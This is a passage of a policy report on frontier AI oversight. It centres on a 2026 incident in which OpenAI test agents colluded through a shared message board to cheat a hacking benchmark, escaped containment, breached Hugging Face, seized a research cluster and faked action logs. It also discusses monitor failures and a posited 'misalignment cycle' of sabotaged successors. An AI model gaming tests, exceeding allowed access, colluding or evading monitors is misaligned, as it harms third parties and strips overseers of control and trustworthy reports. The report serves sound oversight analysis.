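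Better tests can reduce the dilemma but not remove it. Some of the most useful evidence comes from outside planned tests. In its system card for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk that misaligned models will cause a catastrophe from "very low" to "low" because of recent disclosures about how models behaved in cybersecurity evaluations. CSIS recommends that government agencies buying frontier systems require repeated evaluations, incident reports and a new assessment after any material change in performance.

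When a test is inconclusive, adopting safeguards provisionally, as was done for Opus 4, is probably the most defensible approach, provided that the safeguards can actually be removed later. A developer could adopt them at once, state publicly what evidence would justify removing them, and set a date for the decision. People who think the danger is exaggerated would then have a fair chance to show it, while the safeguards would already be in place in case they are wrong.

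## Capability gains inside companies before release

Developers use their new models long before the public does. They test a model during training and then use it for their own research, often with access to company code and enough computing power to run thousands of copies. This is called internal deployment, and a dangerous new ability will usually appear there first. Safeguards that aren't required until release, such as the full set at OpenAI's High level, may therefore come too late.

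A release threshold does not apply to a model the company does not plan to release, and outsiders may not know it exists. Chan and colleagues found that existing reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify which figures to report. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* notes that Europe's reporting rules may not cover the unreleased model behind the most serious incident of 2026.

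### The Hugging Face incident

In early July 2026, OpenAI set tens of thousands of AI agents to work on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must exploit a software flaw and retrieve a hidden answer as proof. To measure what its models could do, OpenAI ran them without the full safeguards it applies to the models customers use. It intended to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. Most of the trouble came from an internal research prototype about the size of GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI (2026) said it had never intended to release.

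Many of the tasks may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that none of the company's models had ever solved 198 of them, or 22% of the set. Agents stuck on these tasks rarely gave up. They discovered they could leave messages for each other in a software service they all shared, and used it to look for ways to cheat. They got onto the internet, found exposed login details for Hugging Face, and on 11 July began breaking into its servers, where they obtained some private data. By 19 July, they had also taken full control of one of OpenAI's research clusters.

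METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents used the main message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files in about five days. Roughly 700 of the agents joined the attack on Hugging Face. One agent handed out hundreds of assignments, and some agents risked failing their own tasks to gather information for the group.

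Greenblatt (2026), one of the investigators, writes in the summary *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that within four hours the agents had found a way to produce the right answer to any task without solving it. They were trying to get a passing score, however, and after reading the paper describing the benchmark, they expected the scorer to also check how they got the answer. METR concluded that they attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version did not check how answers were produced, so the agents gained nothing from the break-in.

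OpenAI missed several warnings before its agents breached Hugging Face. In late May, an internal team noticed cases of forbidden internet access and an agent using a message board. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a monitoring tool raised an alert on 27 June, two weeks before the attack, but staff decided that the evaluation could continue. On 4 July, the agents' activity crashed a shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it, which happened to erase the messages, and restarted the tests. The agents had a new board by 8 July. Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI did not connect it to its own agents until 20 July.

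OpenAI limited METR's investigation to events up to 13 July, so METR did not examine the takeover of OpenAI's research cluster. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions beyond what the report notes. The investigators spent six days on site and had to rely on "often-unreliable AI agents" to analyse more than a thousand very long transcripts. The count of messages is probably accurate, but motives are harder to establish this way.

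### Ability, behaviour and containment

The agents found previously unknown flaws and combined them to breach two companies' defences, which took considerable hacking ability. Pachocki said that OpenAI had not been monitoring the model because it underestimated what the model could do (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

The agents' ability came partly from their number. METR found that together they reached milestones that none could have reached alone, so testing agents one at a time would have understated the danger. For example, if each agent had a 1 in 10,000 chance of finding a way out of its test environment, there would be an 86% chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents would succeed, and it could then share the method with the others.

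The agents' hacking ability does not explain why they attacked another company. OpenAI later found that a model could be more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure during ExploitGym when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The software and instructions affect how a model behaves but leave the skill in its weights. OpenAI also found that cheating and unauthorised communication had become more common during a training run that contributed to the main model, and that training had reinforced some of the cheating. A few agents identified the attack as wrong and refused to take part, but most of those active on the board on 11 July joined in.

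Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reports that Anthropic and Meta, like OpenAI, saw models escape their test environments. It also reports that AISI recorded 19 unsanctioned actions during its own hacking tests, most by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol.

The incident also shows how hard it is to contain a capable model while giving it realistic work. Agents need to install software, and the service that let them do so also let them communicate and escape. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is plausible, but OpenAI improved its monitors with hindsight, and staff did not stop the tests after the warnings they did receive.

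### OpenAI's pause and what happened next

Immediately after the incident, OpenAI stopped frontier models in its research clusters from running code or using tools with internet access, then let some of this work resume under tighter controls. It then paused reinforcement learning for two weeks and put its largest planned run on hold, steps it announced in August. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI had never paused any development over safety before. OpenAI was responding both to the incident and to Astra's suspected Critical rating for hacking.

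OpenAI also began to monitor far more of its internal work. Detectors now check a model's internal activity at every token and pass suspicious cases to more powerful AI investigators. OpenAI aims to send an alert within 30 minutes of detecting concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must then pause the work unless they establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. A fast-moving agent can do a lot in that hour, but it would have been soon enough to stop the July message board while it was still small.

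This monitoring uses computing power equal to roughly 20% of what OpenAI uses to run the monitored models. Constantin calls this "a fifth of the machine", which overstates it because OpenAI does not monitor everything it runs in this way.

The new controls soon failed. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that in September a research model used a configuration error to gain limited internet access. OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models. 凤凰网's *OpenAI恢复最强AI模型训练，但切断互联网防止意外* (2026) adds that the agents had connected to another company's chatbot. When OpenAI had its own agents attack the few connections it had kept open for tasks such as logging and authentication, they found weaknesses in nearly all of them.

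OpenAI announced on 23 October that it had resumed training, this time without internet access. KSL's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training with enhanced security, no internet access* reports that the restart covered reinforcement learning and internal use of the company's most advanced models. The restart may include the large run on hold since the summer, but OpenAI does not appear to have confirmed this.

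In August, OpenAI had also promised to extend its Preparedness Framework to bring together safeguards for training and deployment. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, describes safeguards for research, internal deployment and release. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), OpenAI automatically stops a training job if monitors detect that the model has reached the internet, and can halt a research model's output within 35 seconds of an instruction. These are improvements, but they are not a new framework. No revised version seems to have appeared by early December, so outsiders still cannot tell which of the new controls OpenAI has committed to keep.

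### Research handed over to AI

The July agents were taking a test, but companies also give agents real work on the next generation of models. In November, *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues at Apollo Research, 2026) described how developers are handing research to AI. The paper divides the process into doing the work, reviewing it and deciding what to do next.

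| Part of research | What companies report | How far AI has taken over |
|---|---|---|
| Doing | Claude writes over 90% of the code Anthropic adopts, and does at least large chunks of over 90% of its research and development work | Far, though people still direct most of the work |
| Reviewing | Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50. OpenAI's figures imply that 0.001–0.01% of internal coding sessions go to further review | Far for monitoring, with little data on who checks the quality of the work |
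| Deciding | People set the overall direction and approve major steps. In one Anthropic project, agents designed every experiment | Little so far |

Pistillo and colleagues conclude that companies are close to having AI carry out all the work. The figures do not quite support that, because the 90% figure for Anthropic's work includes tasks on which people direct the AI closely, and Claude leads only 26%.

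Anthropic's monitors flag one or two transcripts in every thousand, which implies at least 50 million transcripts a week, and people read about one in a million. Reading so few could be enough if the monitors rarely miss anything, but reading flagged transcripts cannot show how much they miss. Suppose Anthropic's staff read 3,000 randomly chosen unflagged transcripts and found nothing wrong. By the rule of three used earlier for failed tests, up to 0.1% of unflagged transcripts could still be bad, or about 50,000 a week.

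The summary of the Apollo paper treats the rise in work that Claude leads as a sign that companies are increasingly handing over safety and deployment decisions to AI. This goes further than the paper's evidence, and the paper itself says that people still make those decisions. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, quotes OpenAI saying that people also still set its priorities and decide whether to scale, pause or deploy systems.

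Pistillo and colleagues expect AI to take over the decisions that people now make, because people slow the process down. Anthropic reports that Claude's sessions spend around 80% of their time waiting for human input. Without that wait, they could finish up to five times as fast, which gives companies a strong reason to remove people from the process.

Pistillo and colleagues' most serious claim is that misalignment could pass from one generation of models to the next. An agent with bad goals might alter the training of its successor, or sabotage the tests that would have exposed the problem. A more capable successor could then do the same. They call this a "misalignment cycle" and say it would not require an intelligence explosion.

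Some of the conditions for such a cycle already exist. Agents help to create training data and analyse test results, and standard alignment tests have failed to distinguish ordinary models from ones that researchers had deliberately trained to misbehave. In July, agents learned to fake parts of the record of their own actions, although METR saw them do so only on a small scale. But the paper does not document an agent corrupting its successor, and the July agents did not closely resemble one that would. They were trying to score well on their own tests, and Greenblatt found that they only rarely seemed to be trying to deceive people, so they had no obvious reason to influence the next model's goals.

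Bad behaviour could also spread without any agent intending it. If agents that tend to cheat write the tasks and scoring rules for the next model, they may leave loopholes that reward cheating, much as OpenAI's training did. This seems the more likely route in the near term, and people who check samples of the tasks have a fair chance of noticing the loopholes.

### Proposals for outside visibility and pacing

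Chan and colleagues want governments to consider making companies report standard indicators to officials and outside auditors. One set would help estimate whether an intelligence explosion is possible, for example by showing how companies divide their research spending among people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. A second would detect the start of one by tracking the share of research that AI produces and how fast algorithms improve. A third would cover oversight, including how a company decides to expand its internal use of a model and any incidents involving internal systems. Pistillo and colleagues propose a similar standard but focus on reviewing and deciding, where losing human control would matter most.

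In July, more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government in a letter to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". In a report, the Institute for Progress (IFP) points out that the letter does not justify its main claims or specify any policies. IFP finds good evidence that companies are automating research quickly, but much less evidence about how far this will speed up progress or how dangerous it will be.

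IFP proposes an if-then rule for pacing AI progress. The government would first set thresholds specifying which kinds of automated research are too risky. A company that crossed one would have an incentive to move staff and chips to safety research or to spreading the benefits of existing AI. Progress could still be much faster than it is today. IFP also recommends 23 preparatory measures, including incident reporting, whistleblower protection and at least $84 million a year for the government's AI standards centre.

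The White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September, is less ambitious but closer to taking effect. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that six companies had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due a month later, so the auditors may start work before they have standards to check against.

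Some outsiders already have access inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from 16 November, announced that Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire would assess the company's safeguards, its monitoring and the alignment of its models. They can see far more than a reader of published reports can, but only because OpenAI invited them. METR admitted that some of its judgment calls in its July investigation were affected by worry about discouraging companies from inviting outsiders in future. An auditor with a legal right of access would have less reason to worry about this.

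Voluntary disclosure also lets companies leave incidents unreported. In early September, Kahn reports, evidence emerged that OpenAI agents had taken over a German wiki page, an incident the company had not disclosed. The Decoder describes METR's proposal that companies log all such incidents and have outsiders investigate the worst, or at least review the investigation. Only a legal duty to report would compel disclosure from a company that preferred not to disclose.

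### Cost, secrecy and competition

Safeguards inside a company are expensive. OpenAI delayed research and moved staff to safety work, and The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reports that OpenAI will not charge customers for the monitoring. But the cost looks bearable given how fast effective computing power grows, which is ninefold in Anthropic's example of a normal year. Even if monitoring added 20% to the cost of everything a company ran, growth at that rate would offset the increase in about a month. Reporting a few indicators would cost far less than monitoring.

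Secrecy gives companies a stronger reason to object. How a company divides its chips between experiments and AI researchers could reveal its strategy to rivals, and a detailed account of internal systems could help spies. Confidential reports to auditors or officials would reduce the risk of informing rivals, but each extra person with access adds to the risk of spying. OpenAI and Anthropic already publish figures on how much work their agents do, so companies can evidently share much of what outsiders want. But each company chooses its own measures, so readers cannot compare the figures.

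Competition is the strongest objection to slowing down, and was Anthropic's main reason for dropping its apparent promise to pause. When OpenAI paused in August, Anthropic said its own safeguards prevented the kind of behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). That confidence was hard to justify given Mythos 5's record in AISI's tests. Kahn reports that Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common and wants mandatory safety frameworks with outside auditors, but also thinks the need to build defences is the best reason to keep training smarter models quickly.

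The objection is much weaker against reporting, because a rule that applies to every company does not put the careful ones at a disadvantage, and a government could require reports from its own companies straight away. It is stronger against pacing, which would also have to bind developers in other countries, and no government can yet check reliably what a foreign data centre is training. IFP therefore wants work to begin now on hardware and data centres that would let countries verify each other's claims. Until that technology exists, an international agreement to slow down would depend largely on trust and intelligence gathering.
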